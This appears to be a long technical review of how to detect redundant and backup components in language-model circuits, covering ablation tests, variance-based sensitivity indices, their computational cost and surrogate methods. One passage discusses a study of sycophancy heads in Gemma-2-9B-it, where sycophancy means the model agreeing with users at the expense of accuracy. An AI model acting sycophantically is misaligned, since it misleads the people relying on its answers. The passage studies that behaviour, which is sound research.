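Treating everything outside the circuit as one block can hide components whose effects cancel. If one omitted head adds 0.5 to the logit difference and another subtracts 0.5, the gap between the full model and the circuit is zero and the circuit passes. Masking the two heads separately would expose both. A large gap shows that something is missing, but not which component.

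Random sampling can also miss the subsets that matter. Suppose GPT-2 small had a ninth backup that contributed only when the three name movers and the eight known backups were all removed. At q = 0.5, K contains those eleven heads in one of every 2,048 draws on average. If the ninth backup also needed all four S-inhibition heads, the right subset would come up once in 32,768 draws. Removing one role at a time would miss it too, because that never removes the name movers and the backups together. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) repeat an earlier objection that too few samples of K make the test unreliable. They instead remove the whole circuit from the model and measure how much task performance drops. This takes one measurement, but a circuit that leaves out all the backups can still pass if it includes a single part that every route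 needs.

Gong and colleagues applied a version of the completeness test with only one K, the three name movers. They measured how much the circuit and the full model each lost when these heads were removed, and took the difference. A circuit without backups had a difference of 0.47. Adding the top eight CoAx heads reduced it to 0.24, better than the documented circuit's 0.30, while adding eight random heads left it at 0.50. Adding heads chosen for their large effect after the name movers were removed gave the lowest difference, 0.18, but only one of the eight documented backups was among them. So a circuit can do well on one K by including heads that happen to balance the total.

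### Searching again after removal

A researcher can also delete the circuit and run the discovery method again on what remains. Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026) did this in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, using a task about living and non-living things. After "The bridge was inspected by the", a model should predict a person, while after "The bridge was flooded by the" it should predict something like a storm. They used EAP-IG to find the initial circuits in GPT-2 small, Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 3 4B, each of which recovered at least 85% of the model's behaviour.

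| Model | Best faithfulness after deleting the full circuit | Best faithfulness after deleting the top 20 connections |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.0004 | 0.024 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.0002 | 0.033 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.0001 | 0.056 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.00003 | 0.016 |

The second search found practically nothing in any of the four models. This is unsurprising, because the same paper found that ablating the top 20 connections, with the rest of the model intact, already reduced faithfulness to between 0.014 and 0.056. No other part of the model was making up for the loss, so there was little for a second search to find.

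This is good evidence that nothing can replace those 20 connections as a group, but backups for particular parts of the circuit could still exist. The first MLP layer, and especially its connection from the input, was among the most important parts of the circuits. Removing such a part also disables any backup that depends on it. The same problem would arise with the indirect object circuit, because its backup name movers receive input from the S-inhibition heads. Deleting the whole circuit would remove those heads, so a second search could miss backups that are known to exist. Deleting the components for one role at a time would be a fairer test for backups. Punzo and colleagues also acknowledge that their search could have missed redundancy that is spread over many connections or visible only on other data.

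### Combining noising and denoising

When a researcher doesn't know where to start, one option is to use the fact that noising misses OR-like structure and denoising misses AND-like structure. Chen and colleagues run a discovery method once in each direction and compare the two circuits edge by edge:

- An edge found only by noising belongs to an AND gate.
- An edge found only by denoising belongs to an OR gate.
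- An edge found by both belongs to an ADDER gate, where each input contributes separately.

They checked this on GPT-2 small by removing one or two edges into the same component. For AND edges, removing two did about as much damage as removing one. For OR edges, removing one did very little. For ADDER edges, removing two did considerably more damage than removing one.

They also merged the two circuits and compared the result with a noising-only circuit of the same size, using three discovery methods, three tasks and sizes from 100 to 5,000 edges. The merged circuits were about as faithful, but deleting them from the model did more damage, as expected if they include more of the redundant routes. The merged circuits were also more stable. Across 30 random seeds on the indirect object task, two noising-only 5,000-edge circuits found by Edge Pruning differed by about 510 more edges, on average,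 than two merged ones.

The sorting of edges also makes sense given the heads' roles. In the indirect object circuit, the edges into an OR gate nearly always came from heads with the same role, such as several induction heads feeding one S-inhibition head, while the edges into an AND gate came from heads with different roles. For example, an induction head needed both a duplicate-token head and a previous-token head.

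The main difficulty is what Chen and colleagues call misalignment. If the noising circuit is much larger than the denoising one, it contains weak ADDER edges that the denoising circuit is too small to include, and the comparison mislabels them as AND. If the denoising circuit is larger, it mislabels ADDER edges as OR. Chen and colleagues therefore make the two circuits the same size. They support this choice with one test of a 100-edge noising circuit against denoising circuits of 60 to 140 edges, and then apply it to circuits 50 times larger.

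Comparing circuits of equal size also forces the method to find as many AND edges as OR edges, whatever the model contains, because two sets of the same size always have equally many members that the other lacks. The method would therefore be wrong about a circuit with many backups and few strict dependencies. Removing one edge and then two, as in the check above, gives better evidence for an individual gate than comparing circuits does.

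Intervening on edges rather than whole heads can also hide compensation. Chen and colleagues find that the three name movers feed the output through an ADDER gate, even though other heads take over when these are ablated. Both findings can be true because corrupting the edge from a name mover to the output leaves the name mover's signal to later heads unchanged, so those heads don't compensate. Ablating the whole head changes that signal and triggers the backups.

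### Pairs, substitutes and gates

Another approach is to ablate components together and compare the damage with the sum of their separate effects:

additivity ratio = joint damage / sum of single damages.

Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, used this ratio to study sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy, in Gemma-2-9B-it. They prompted the model to be agreeable out of warmth, a desire for approval, or fear of conflict. In the warmth condition they tested six pairs of heads. They called three pairs synergistic, with ratios between 1.43 and 1.74, and the other three strongly redundant, with ratios between 0.16 and 0.28. Ablating the six highest-priority heads together gave ratios from 0.17 to 0.24 across the three conditions, so they concluded that these heads compensate for each other almost entirely.

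The word "redundant" is misleading here. An OR pair has an infinite ratio, because only the joint ablation does any damage. An AND pair has a ratio of 0.5, because either single ablation already does all the damage. Hidden backups therefore give ratios above 1. In GPT-2 small, Gong and colleagues found this pattern in the logit difference:

| Heads ablated | Sum of single effects | Joint effect | Ratio |
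|---|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.9 |
| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.8 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 | 1.9 |

Neither group looks unusual by itself. The redundancy appears only when both are removed, so a researcher who tested the wrong group would have missed it.

There is a further problem with the sycophancy ratios. Jain and colleagues measured damage by KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's predictions move, and for small changes this grows with the square of the change in logits. Suppose that ablating one head changes the logits by u, ablating another changes them by v, and ablating both changes them by exactly u + v, with no interaction at all. The ratio is then roughly

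|u + v|² / (|u|² + |v|²),

where the bars denote size. This is 2 if the two changes are identical, 1 if they are unrelated and 0 if they are opposite. All six pairs fall in that range. For a larger group the upper limit is the number of heads, and the group ratios are well within it. Heads that merely push the output in similar or opposite directions could produce every ratio in the study, so the ratios don't establish either synergy or compensation. The logit difference doesn't have this problem, because effects that add up give a ratio of 1.

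Conditional functional substitutability tests whether one particular head can do another's job. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Does Not Mean Useful*, remove head i, turn the output of head j up or down to whatever level best restores the model's original predictions, and calculate

substitutability = 1 − (damage left after adjusting j) / (damage from removing i).

A value of 1 means complete recovery. The measure identifies the substitute and is directional, since j may be able to replace i but not the reverse. In the Qwen2.5 family, the average for the best available substitute rose from 0.27 at 1.5 billion parameters to 0.44 at 14 billion. The formula divides by the damage from removing i, so the researchers calculate it only when that damage exceeds a threshold. This excludes any head with a perfect backup, because removing it does no damage. The comparison also covers only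 heads in the same layer, whereas the best-known backups are often in later layers. Because the researcher adjusts j, a high value shows that j could fill in for i, even if it never does so unaided.

Causal head gating is closer to a search for redundancy. In *Causal Head Gating*, Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025) give each head an adjustable gate between 0 (off) and 1 (on), and train the gates to preserve performance on a task. They do this twice from the same starting point, once with a slight pressure to keep heads on and once with a slight pressure to turn them off. A head counts as helpful if it stays on despite pressure to turn off, interfering if it turns off despite pressure to stay on, and irrelevant if it follows the pressure both times.

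In an OR pair, the pressure to turn heads off removes one head and keeps the other, and which one it keeps may depend on chance. Repeating the training with different random seeds can therefore reveal the pair. Nam and colleagues used ten seeds on four Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They found that 84% of heads were helpful or interfering in at least one seed, but few had the same role in every seed. On a grammar task, about 70% of heads helped at least once, but at most 1.5% in any model always helped. Roles were more consistent on mathematics, where 18% to 38% of heads always helped.

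A model with many interchangeable heads would produce this variation, although unstable training could cause some of it. If k heads are equally good and each run keeps one of them at random, the chance that all ten runs miss a given head is 1.7% when k = 3 and 35% when k = 10. A weak backup would be missed more often, because every run would select the stronger original.

### Which test suits which problem?

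The table compares the tests and the total-order index on three points. The last column covers the case where any one of three components can supply the answer.

| Test | Must the researcher name something first? | Does it identify the partner? | Does it catch three-way redundancy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoAx | Yes, the components to remove | Yes, for the supplied set as a whole | Only if the set contains two of the three |
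| Subset knockout | Yes, a finished circuit | No | Only if K removes every copy inside the circuit |
| Rediscovery after removal | Yes, a circuit to delete | Yes, if the backup can work without the deleted parts | Depends on the method used for the second search |
| Noising plus denoising | No | Partly, by grouping edges into the same component | Yes, unless another necessary part is also corrupted |
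| Pairwise ablation | No, if the researcher tests every pair | Yes | No |
| Substitutability | No | Yes | No, since removing one does no damage |
| Causal head gating | No | Not directly | Usually, with enough seeds |
| Total-order index | No | No | Yes, if the masks remove enough components |

The total-order index has the clearest advantage when several components can do the same job and the researcher suspects none of them. With three interchangeable components, each one matters only when the other two are removed. This happens in a quarter of masks at p = 0.5, so each component has an index of 0.57. Removing any two of them has no effect, and CoAx finds nothing if the researcher starts with only one of the three.

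Denoising would find the same three components with less computation. But it fails if the answer also needs a fourth component that the corrupted prompt has disabled, whereas random masks can still reveal the three. Of these measures, only the index gives an upper bound on how much variance a group of omitted components could account for.

When the main components are already known, CoAx is the better tool because it measures the other heads with only those components removed, which is the condition that defines a backup. Random masks rarely remove all three name movers at p = 0.9. At p = 0.5 they also remove half the model, so a high index could reflect unrelated damage.

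A researcher could first use the index to find heads whose importance single ablation underestimates, then supply one of them to CoAx as S and see which other heads become more important. The interaction between two components is the same whichever one is removed first, so supplying a backup as S can identify the component it replaces, provided that removing the backup makes the original matter more. With three-way redundancy, the researcher would have to supply two of the high-scoring heads together.

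A total-order index could be tested on the documented backups in GPT-2 small, where CoAx scored 94.1% in 283 runs. The comparison would favour CoAx somewhat, because Wang and colleagues identified those backups by removing the same three name movers that CoAx removes. A fairer comparison would also hold each method's highest-ranked heads at their original outputs after removing the name movers, and measure how much performance drops. Gong and colleagues did this for the top eight CoAx heads, and the logit difference fell by 0.90, compared with 0.57 for the eight documented backups. This suggests that some of the compensation comes from heads missing from the published list.

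## How many model runs does the check need?

CoAx scored 141 of GPT-2 small's heads with 283 masks. The standard method for estimating total-order indices would take 145,000 masks for all 144 heads, because it averages each head's effect over a thousand states of the others. Redundancy among several heads can greatly increase the number of masks needed. Other methods need fewer masks, but each can miss some of the components that the index is meant to find.

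### Two tables and their hybrids

Puy, Lo Piano and colleagues (2022) describe the usual design in *sensobol*, a software package for these indices. The analyst draws two tables of random inputs, A and B, each with N rows (one per sample) and k columns (one per factor). In a circuit analysis, each row is a mask. For each factor i, the analyst makes a hybrid table by copying A and replacing column i with column i of B. A row of A and the corresponding row of the hybrid can therefore differ only in factor i. The accompanying table shows one row for a model with four components.

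| Table | Component 1 | Component 2 | Component 3 | Component 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Hybrid 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Hybrid 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Hybrid 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Hybrid 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The analyst runs the model on every row of A and of the k hybrids, then applies a formula that Jansen published in 1999:

S_Tᵢ ≈ Σ [f(row of A) − f(same row of hybrid i)]² / (2N · Var(f)),

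where the sum runs over the N rows. This takes N(k + 1) runs. First-order indices usually require running B as well, since B and hybrid i have only factor i in common, and that raises the total to N(k + 2).

With masks, a researcher can save runs in two ways that most simulators don't allow. The first is to skip any hybrid that is identical to A, such as hybrids 2 and 3 in the example. This happens whenever the redrawn entry matches the old one, which is half the time at p = 0.5 and 82% of the time at p = 0.9. The second is to flip entry i in every row instead of redrawing it, and put the differences into the mask formula. At p = 0.5, this gives about the same accuracy with half as many runs. The signed average of those differences also gives the first-order index, so there is no need to run B.

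### Choosing an estimator

Jansen's formula is one of several. In *A comprehensive comparison of total-order estimators for global sensitivity analysis*, Puy, Becker and colleagues (2020) tested eight of them on thousands of randomly generated problems. Each problem had 3 to 100 inputs, a budget of roughly 10 to 1,000 runs, and a function built from ten simple curves with some two-way and three-way interactions.

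Four estimators, including Jansen's, ranked the inputs well, with a median correlation of about 0.9 between estimated and true ranks. Three others had medians of about 0.35, and the last had a median of about 0.2. The weaker formulas sometimes reversed the true ranking, often while producing impossible indices below 0 or above 1. Jansen's formula can't give a negative index because it averages squares. It was among the best three at estimating the indices' values.

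The good estimators needed few runs. With 2 to 20 runs per input, the rankings from Jansen's estimator had a correlation of about 0.9 with the true rankings, and with 40 to 60 they were almost perfect. If each head counts as one input, 40 to 60 runs per input would mean roughly 6,000 to 9,000 masks for 144 heads.

That figure is probably too optimistic for hidden backups. Puy and colleagues used test functions with no interactions among more than three inputs, and designed them so that about a fifth of the inputs caused most of the effects. One of their two ranking scores also gave extra weight to the most important inputs. Jansen's formula may also have had a small advantage, because they used it with a larger sample to calculate the "true" indices.

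Lo Piano, Ferretti and colleagues (2020), in *Variance-based sensitivity analysis*, found that designs with two base tables outperform designs with more, and that concentrating runs on the most important factors improves the estimates. A search for backups that concentrates runs this way could miss some, since a backup may look unimportant in the first few hundred runs. It would be safer to spend the extra runs on components whose importance is still uncertain.

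### The bill for GPT-2 small

With 144 heads and N = 1,000, the standard design takes 145,000 masks. Averaging each mask's score over 100 prompts brings the total to 14.5 million prompt runs, which is feasible for such a small model. Aghilar and colleagues ran their ten-head experiment on one CPU. At that speed, the 14.5 million runs would take between a day and a half and a week, depending on whether the reported 21 minutes covered all five seeds or just one.

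The check takes much more computation on larger models. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, so it would need about seven times as many masks as GPT-2 small, and each run would take roughly 70 times as much computation. The total computation would be nearly 500 times as much.

Checking edges takes even more runs because there are so many of them. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) counts 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small, of which 28,512 connect one attention head to another. Each pair of heads in different layers has three edges, because the earlier head can affect the later head's queries, keys or values. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) gives the same count of head-to-head edges. The number is higher still if each token position has its own edges. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) reports an average of about 593,000 for GPT-2 small on one version of the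 indirect object task, and 25.7 million for Llama-3-8B.

| Factors in GPT-2 small | Number | Masks at N = 1,000 | Prompt runs at 100 prompts each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer-level groups | 24 | 25,000 | 2.5 million |
| Attention heads | 144 | 145,000 | 14.5 million |
| Edges | 32,491 | 32.5 million | 3.2 billion |
| Edges at each token position | 593,000 | 593 million | 59 billion |

Bhaskar and colleagues already consider ACDC's edge-by-edge search impractical for a 13-billion-parameter model with 3.88 million edges. Computing total-order indices would take about a thousand times as many runs per edge.

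A researcher could check only the 1,051 head-to-head edges that *The Communication Map of a Transformer* selects with a statistical test. That would take about a million masks, but it would miss any backup route that the test rejected.

### Why deep redundancy is expensive

N = 1,000 may not be enough even for heads. Suppose m interchangeable components can each supply the answer. Ablating one of them has an effect only if the other m − 1 are already ablated, which happens with probability

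q^(m−1).

For m = 5, that is one mask in 16 at p = 0.5 and one in 10,000 at p = 0.9. The table shows how many rows a researcher needs for a 95% chance of seeing one component's effect at least once, and how many to estimate its average squared effect with a standard error of 20%. Both counts apply when the researcher flips the component in every row.

| Interchangeable components | p | Masks in which one of them matters | Rows for a 95% chance of seeing its effect | Rows for a 20% standard error |
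|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 in 2 | 5 | 25 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 1 in 10 | 29 | 225 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 1 in 4 | 11 | 75 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 1 in 100 | 299 | 2,475 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 in 16 | 47 | 375 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 250,000 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 1 in 512 | 1,533 | 12,775 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 25 billion |

Each row needs 145 runs if the researcher scores all 144 heads. Detecting a given member of a five-way group at p = 0.9 would therefore take about 4.3 million masks, and measuring its effect to within 20% would take 36 million. At p = 0.5, the same measurement would take about 54,000.

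GPT-2 small's documented backup heads raise the same problem. At p = 0.9, there is a 37% chance that no row in a sample of 1,000 removes all three name movers together. Such a sample would provide no information about what head 10.2 does without them.

### Fewer runs through screening and grouping

Analysts often use Max Morris's 1991 screening method when a simulator is too slow for a full analysis. Each walk starts from a random point and changes the factors one at a time, in random order, without resetting them. With k factors, a walk takes k + 1 runs and gives one effect per factor. Analysts typically use 4 to 10 walks, then compare the factors by the average size of their effects and how much those effects vary.

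For 144 heads, ten walks take 1,450 masks. With masks at p = 0.5, each step of a walk compares a component's two states against a random background, just as the flipped rows do. The same runs could therefore give a rough total-order index. Morris screening is essentially the full analysis with N = 10, and it needs fewer runs only because the sample is smaller. Ten walks would miss a given member of an OR pair only 0.1% of the time, but would miss a given member of a three-way group 6% of the time and of a five-way group 52% of the time.

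Grouping reduces the number of factors, and there are two ways to do it, with different weaknesses. The first is to keep or ablate a whole group together. This exposes redundancy within the group, because its members can't replace each other, but members with opposite effects can cancel out, as they can in the completeness test.

The second way is to keep an independent coin toss for each component but swap a whole block of columns from B at once. This gives the share of variance that involves any component in the block, so opposite effects can't cancel out. If the block's index is exactly zero, so is the index of every component in it. This method also takes 25,000 masks for 24 blocks.

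A block swap can also check whether a finished circuit is complete. The researcher makes one hybrid table, in which all the columns outside the circuit come from B. With N = 1,000, this takes only 2,000 masks and gives the joint index of everything outside the circuit. For GPT-2 small, the index is unlikely to be near zero, since the 118 heads outside the published circuit have a large joint effect. The researcher could then split those heads into smaller blocks and continue with the blocks that score high.

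Guo and colleagues worked from groups to heads in this way, but changed one group at a time. On factual recall, they first identified the attention group in layer 9, then traced its effect to head 9.8, which earlier research had linked to retrieving facts.

Quasi-random sampling reduces the number of runs needed by spreading the samples more evenly than random sampling does. It reduced the errors in estimated indices for seven of the eight formulas in the 2020 comparison. For masks, it can bring the number of rows in which four particular heads are all missing closer to the expected number, but it doesn't raise that expected number. The guide to *sensobol* recommends quasi-random sampling as a default, but notes that ordinary random numbers may be more accurate when high-order interactions matter. Deep redundancy is an example of such interactions.

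### Replacing the model with a surrogate

Another option is to fit a fast approximation, called a surrogate or emulator, to a limited number of model runs and calculate the indices from the emulator. *Emulator-based global sensitivity analysis for flow-like landslide run-out models* (2020) used 30,000 emulator evaluations for just three inputs. The estimates settled only once N was above about 4,000, and reaching that with the original simulator would have taken a great deal of computing time.

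For a language model, the surrogate would predict the score from the mask. Any function of a mask is a sum of parity terms, one for each set of components. A set's term changes sign whenever one of its components switches state, and its coefficient F(S) measures how much the term contributes. At p = 0.5, the squared coefficients are the terms of the variance decomposition, so

S_Tᵢ = (sum of F(S)² over sets that include i) / (sum of F(S)² over all non-empty sets).

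A good surrogate therefore gives every component's index without any further runs of the model.

Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, fit such a surrogate on the assumption that only a few coefficients are large. They choose masks so that the coefficients add together in a limited number of bins. When a bin contains just one large coefficient, they shift the masks, observe how its sign changes, and use an error-correcting code to identify the set it belongs to.

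SPEX needs about 20,000 runs for 100 features. The number of runs grows with the logarithm of the number of features, so 144 heads should need only 8% more, or about 22,000. Kang and colleagues used SPEX to explain the effect of up to about 1,000 input features, such as the words in a film review. In "Her acting never fails to impress", it identified "never" and "fails" as a pair, while methods that don't model interactions credited each word separately with making the review positive. SPEX can fail when the output depends on many interactions.

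In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) reduced the number of runs by roughly another factor of ten. They noticed that important interactions are usually hierarchical, so if a set of three features has a large coefficient, the pairs within it usually do too. When they removed one feature from an important set, the remaining set was also important more than 80% of the time. They therefore fit gradient-boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees and learn this kind of structure well, and calculated the coefficients from the trees. In most of their experiments they used between 2 and 8 times n log₂ n masks for n features, which would be about 2,000 to 8,000 masks for 144 heads.

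### Pruning attention heads with ProxySPEX

Butler and colleagues also applied the method to attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They ran 5,000 random masks with zero ablation for each of three ranges of layers (1–3, 14–16 and 30–32), each with 96 heads. The score was the model's accuracy on 120 multiple-choice questions about US history. They then used the surrogate to choose which heads to keep, and tested the pruned model on the other 111 questions.

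In all nine comparisons, covering three ranges of layers and three levels of pruning, ProxySPEX had higher accuracy than both a linear surrogate that ignored interactions and the best of 5,000 random choices. The gains ranged from 1% to 11%. The smallest amount to only one or two questions, so the overall pattern is more convincing than most of the individual results.

The surrogates also show how much of the variation came from interactions:

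| Layers | Heads acting separately | Interactions within a layer | Interactions across layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 80% | 8% | 12% |
| 14–16 | 67% | 23% | 10% |
| 30–32 | 51% | 39% | 10% |

This is very close to a variance decomposition over joint ablations of heads, although Butler and colleagues don't report an index for each head. Every interaction counts towards the total-order indices of at least two heads, so if the surrogates are accurate, the indices add up to at least 1.20 in the early layers, 1.33 in the middle layers and 1.49 in the last layers. Single ablation should therefore be least reliable in the last layers, where the indirect object circuit also has its backup heads.

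Some of the interactions within layers may come from the method itself. After removing heads, Butler and colleagues scaled up the outputs of the remaining heads in the same layer to make up for the missing ones. This makes each head's effect depend on how many others are present, even if the heads don't otherwise interact. The experiment also left all other layers intact, so later layers could compensate for anything removed from the early and middle ranges.

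### What would a surrogate miss?

ProxySPEX relies on hierarchy, and a pure XOR has none. Neither component has any effect on average at p = 0.5, so the only coefficient that matters is the one for the pair. A decision tree splits at each step on the component that best predicts the output, so it would split on a member of the pair first only by chance. With 144 heads, it would more often split on an irrelevant one.

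Butler and colleagues confirmed this weakness in a simulation with ten random sets of five features. Each set mattered only as a whole, and boosted trees performed poorly. Jansen's formula would work for an XOR pair, since flipping either component always changes the answer.

Ordinary redundancy is much less of a problem. Each component in an OR pair has its own average effect, so the tree can split on either one first. Head 11.2, which hurts in the intact model and helps without the name movers, should also be detectable even if its effects cancel on average. The name movers have their own average effects, so a tree can split on one of them first and then on head 11.2, whose effect differs between the two branches. However, the evidence for hierarchy comes from words and image patches, and nobody seems to have measured it for attention heads.

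Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) describe a follow-up method in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* that corrects some of the surrogate's errors. It subtracts the surrogate's predictions from the real outputs and estimates what is left over. Across 54 datasets, the method had lower error than ProxySPEX. The correction works well for single components, but its noise grows quickly with the size of the interaction. For interactions of up to k components out of n, the paper recommends many more than n^(k−1) runs. With 144 heads, that means many more than 144 runs for pairs and many more than 20,736 for triples. In medium-sized problems, the correction helped only above about 10,000 runs.

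Checking a surrogate's overall accuracy on new masks is easy, but a surrogate that does well can still miss a backup component. If it explains 90% of the variance, the effect of a component with a total-order index of 0.05 could lie entirely in the unexplained 10%. Running the surrogate more often doesn't help. *Confidence intervals for sensitivity indices using reduced-basis metamodels* (2011) separates the surrogate's approximation error from sampling error. With the sample fixed at 300, a better surrogate reduced only the approximation error, so a confidence interval has to account for both.

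### When can a researcher trust the results?

Analysts usually measure sampling error with the bootstrap. They draw N rows from the existing sample with replacement, recalculate every index, and repeat this many times. The middle 95% of the values for each index gives its confidence interval, without running the model again. *Sensitivity analysis methods in the biomedical sciences* (2020) suggests this approach for complex models. Guo and colleagues used 1,000 resamples and also counted how often one group's index was higher than another's, to test the groups' ranking directly.

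Sarrazin, Pianosi and Wagener (2016), in *Global Sensitivity Analysis of environmental models*, distinguish three kinds of convergence:

- The values have converged when the indices stop changing. Their criterion is that the widest 95% interval is narrower than about 0.05.
- The ranking has converged when the order of the factors stops changing.
- The screening has converged when the division into influential and negligible factors stops changing.

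Ranking and screening can converge well before the index values do. In one reviewed study, the values needed N = 12,000, but fewer than 2,000 were enough to rank the most important factors. For an OR pair with p = 0.5 and N = 1,000, the 95% interval for each component's index runs from about 0.63 to 0.71, even if the total variance is known exactly. That is too wide for the 0.05 criterion, which would take about 2,700 rows to meet, but a few dozen rows are enough to tell either component from one that does nothing.

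Sarrazin and colleagues found no sample size that works for every model. Other studies they cite used N = 3,000 for 5 factors and N = 8,192 for 18. If the 144 heads needed N = 12,000, the number of masks would rise to 1.7 million.

A completeness check depends mainly on screening. Sarrazin and colleagues designed their ranking measure to ignore changes in order among factors with low indices, because modellers rarely care about them. Hidden backups may well be among those factors, so a stable ranking of the top heads is weak evidence that the circuit includes every backup.

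Screening also needs a cutoff, and modellers often treat factors with an index below 0.01 as negligible. By the earlier formula, permanently ablating a component at that cutoff causes an error of 2% of the variance at p = 0.5 and 10% at p = 0.9. If all 118 heads outside the indirect object circuit were just below the cutoff, their indices could add up to more than 1, so the cutoff alone would put no useful limit on their joint index. The block swap measures that joint index directly.

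Bootstrap intervals can be badly misleading when an effect is rare. For a five-way group at p = 0.9, there is a 90% chance that 1,000 rows contain no mask in which a given member matters. Every difference for that member is then zero, and so is every bootstrap estimate, so the interval has zero width and easily passes the 0.05 test. But 1,000 rows without an effect establish only, with 95% confidence, that the member matters in fewer than about 0.3% of masks. That is compatible with the true figure of 0.01%, and the member could still supply the answer by itself.

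## Which ablation values and prompts should the index average over?

A head's total-order index is defined only relative to three experimental choices: what replaces the output of an ablated component, how often the masks ablate the other components, and which prompts the researcher runs. Extra runs reduce the sampling error, but researchers who make different choices will still converge on different values.

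### What should replace the missing output?

Suppose several components each add one number to a model's score. On prompt A, a positive score gives the right answer, and each component adds 1. On prompt B, a negative score gives the right answer. Each component adds −0.5, and these outputs plus a constant total −1. The table shows the effect on prompt B of replacing one component's output.

| Replacement | New output | Change in score | New score |
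|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Mean over A and B | 0.25 | +0.75 | −0.25 |
| Output on prompt A | 1 | +1.5 | +0.5 |

Only the value from prompt A flips the answer. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (Khemais, 2026) uses this example, without the row for the mean, to show that patching and ablation measure different things. Patching a component changes the score by the difference between its outputs on the two prompts, while zeroing it changes the score by the size of its output on the current prompt. Neither effect limits the size of the other. For example, if a component writes 5 on every prompt, zeroing it lowers the score by 5, but patching it has no effect.

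No component in this example reacts to the loss of another, so a large patching effect alongside a small ablation effect is not by itself evidence of compensation. Whether the components appear to interact also depends on the output measure. Their effects on the score are additive, but replacing any two components with their means brings the score to +0.5 and flips the answer, while replacing only one does not flip it. A researcher who records only whether the answer is right will therefore find an interaction.

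In *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026), Khemais compared the effects of patching and zeroing components in a pretrained model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. For each of five pairs of indirect object prompts, a search picked six heads or MLP layers whose clean outputs best restored the right answer in a corrupted run. Patching in those outputs recovered at least 96% of the score difference in four pairs and 67% in the fifth. Khemais then zeroed the same components in the clean run. The effects of patching and zeroing differed by 0.224 to 0.852, on a scale where 1 is full recovery. It is unclear how much of this difference comes from the replacement value, because the comparison also switches from restoring components in a corrupted run to removing them from a clean one.

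Li and Janson, in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two kinds of damage. Deletion is the loss of the information that the component carried about the prompt. Spoofing is the extra damage from false information in the replacement, which can make later layers process the prompt as if it were a different one, or push them into states that never occurred in training. Optimal ablation reduces spoofing by using the constant

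a* = the value of a that minimises E[loss(model with a in place of the component, full model)].

Li and Janson search for the best constant to replace a component's output, starting from the mean and adjusting it by gradient descent. If the loss were squared error and everything after the component were linear, the mean would be the best constant. They compare six ablation methods on the heads and MLP layers of GPT-2 small, using the indirect object task. Their reference method, counterfactual ablation, uses the component's output on the same sentence with random names.

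| Method | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation | Optimal ablation's damage as a share of this method's (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.590 | 11.1% |
| Resample | 0.828 | 17.7% |
| Mean | 0.825 | 33.0% |
| Mean over counterfactual prompts | 0.833 | 31.7% |
| Counterfactual | 1 | 88.9% |
| Optimal | 0.907 | 100% |

For the median component, zeroing did nine times as much damage as substituting the best constant. Neither replacement carries any information about the prompt, so all the extra damage is spoofing. Among whole circuits with 1,000 edges kept, the best under optimal ablation had 32% lower loss than the best under counterfactual ablation, 62% lower than under mean ablation and 88% lower than under resample ablation.

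Optimal ablation has two drawbacks here. Li and Janson acknowledge that it may activate mechanisms that the model did not previously use for the task. They think a model is unlikely to have many dormant mechanisms, because redundancy wastes computation, but the backup heads in GPT-2 small are a reason to doubt this. The best constant for one component also depends on which others are ablated. If a researcher refits the constants for every mask, ablating one head changes the values that replace all the other ablated heads, so the difference between two masks no longer measures the effect of that head alone. The constants therefore have to stay fixed across masks.

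Resample ablation introduces noise, because each run depends on which donor prompts the researcher happens to draw. Suppose that this noise makes up 10% of the output's variance, and that the two runs testing a component use fresh donors throughout. At p = 0.5, a component with no effect at all would then get an index of

0.25 × 2 × 0.1 = 0.05,

which is five times the usual cutoff for a negligible factor. Using the same donors in both runs of a pair removes this error. Matching donors to the prompt, as Guo and colleagues do, makes the replacements more typical but does not remove it.

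The amount of interaction also depends on the distance between the original output and its replacement. Vaidyanathan and colleagues moved six heads of GPT-2 small gradually from their clean to their corrupted outputs, and the interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance. If two components both move half as far, and later layers respond smoothly, their separate effects fall by about half and their interaction falls to about a quarter. Variance depends on the squares of these effects, so the ratio of interaction variance to separate-effect variance also falls to about a quarter of its former value. A mild replacement can therefore make a model look almost free of interactions. Consistent with this, the same team found that the correlation between noising and denoising rankings on the indirect object task rose from 0.51 to 0.92 when the corrupted prompt only swapped the two names instead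 of using random ones.

Such details can change how faithful a circuit appears. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) varied the ablation method for three published circuits and often got significantly different faithfulness scores. For the indirect object circuit, ablating the edges outside the circuit instead of the heads outside it raised the recovered logit difference from 87% to nearly 150%. Another circuit retrieves which of three sports an athlete plays. Ablating this circuit with means reduces accuracy to 33%, which is chance level, while resampling pushes the model towards one wrong sport and reduces accuracy to 0%.

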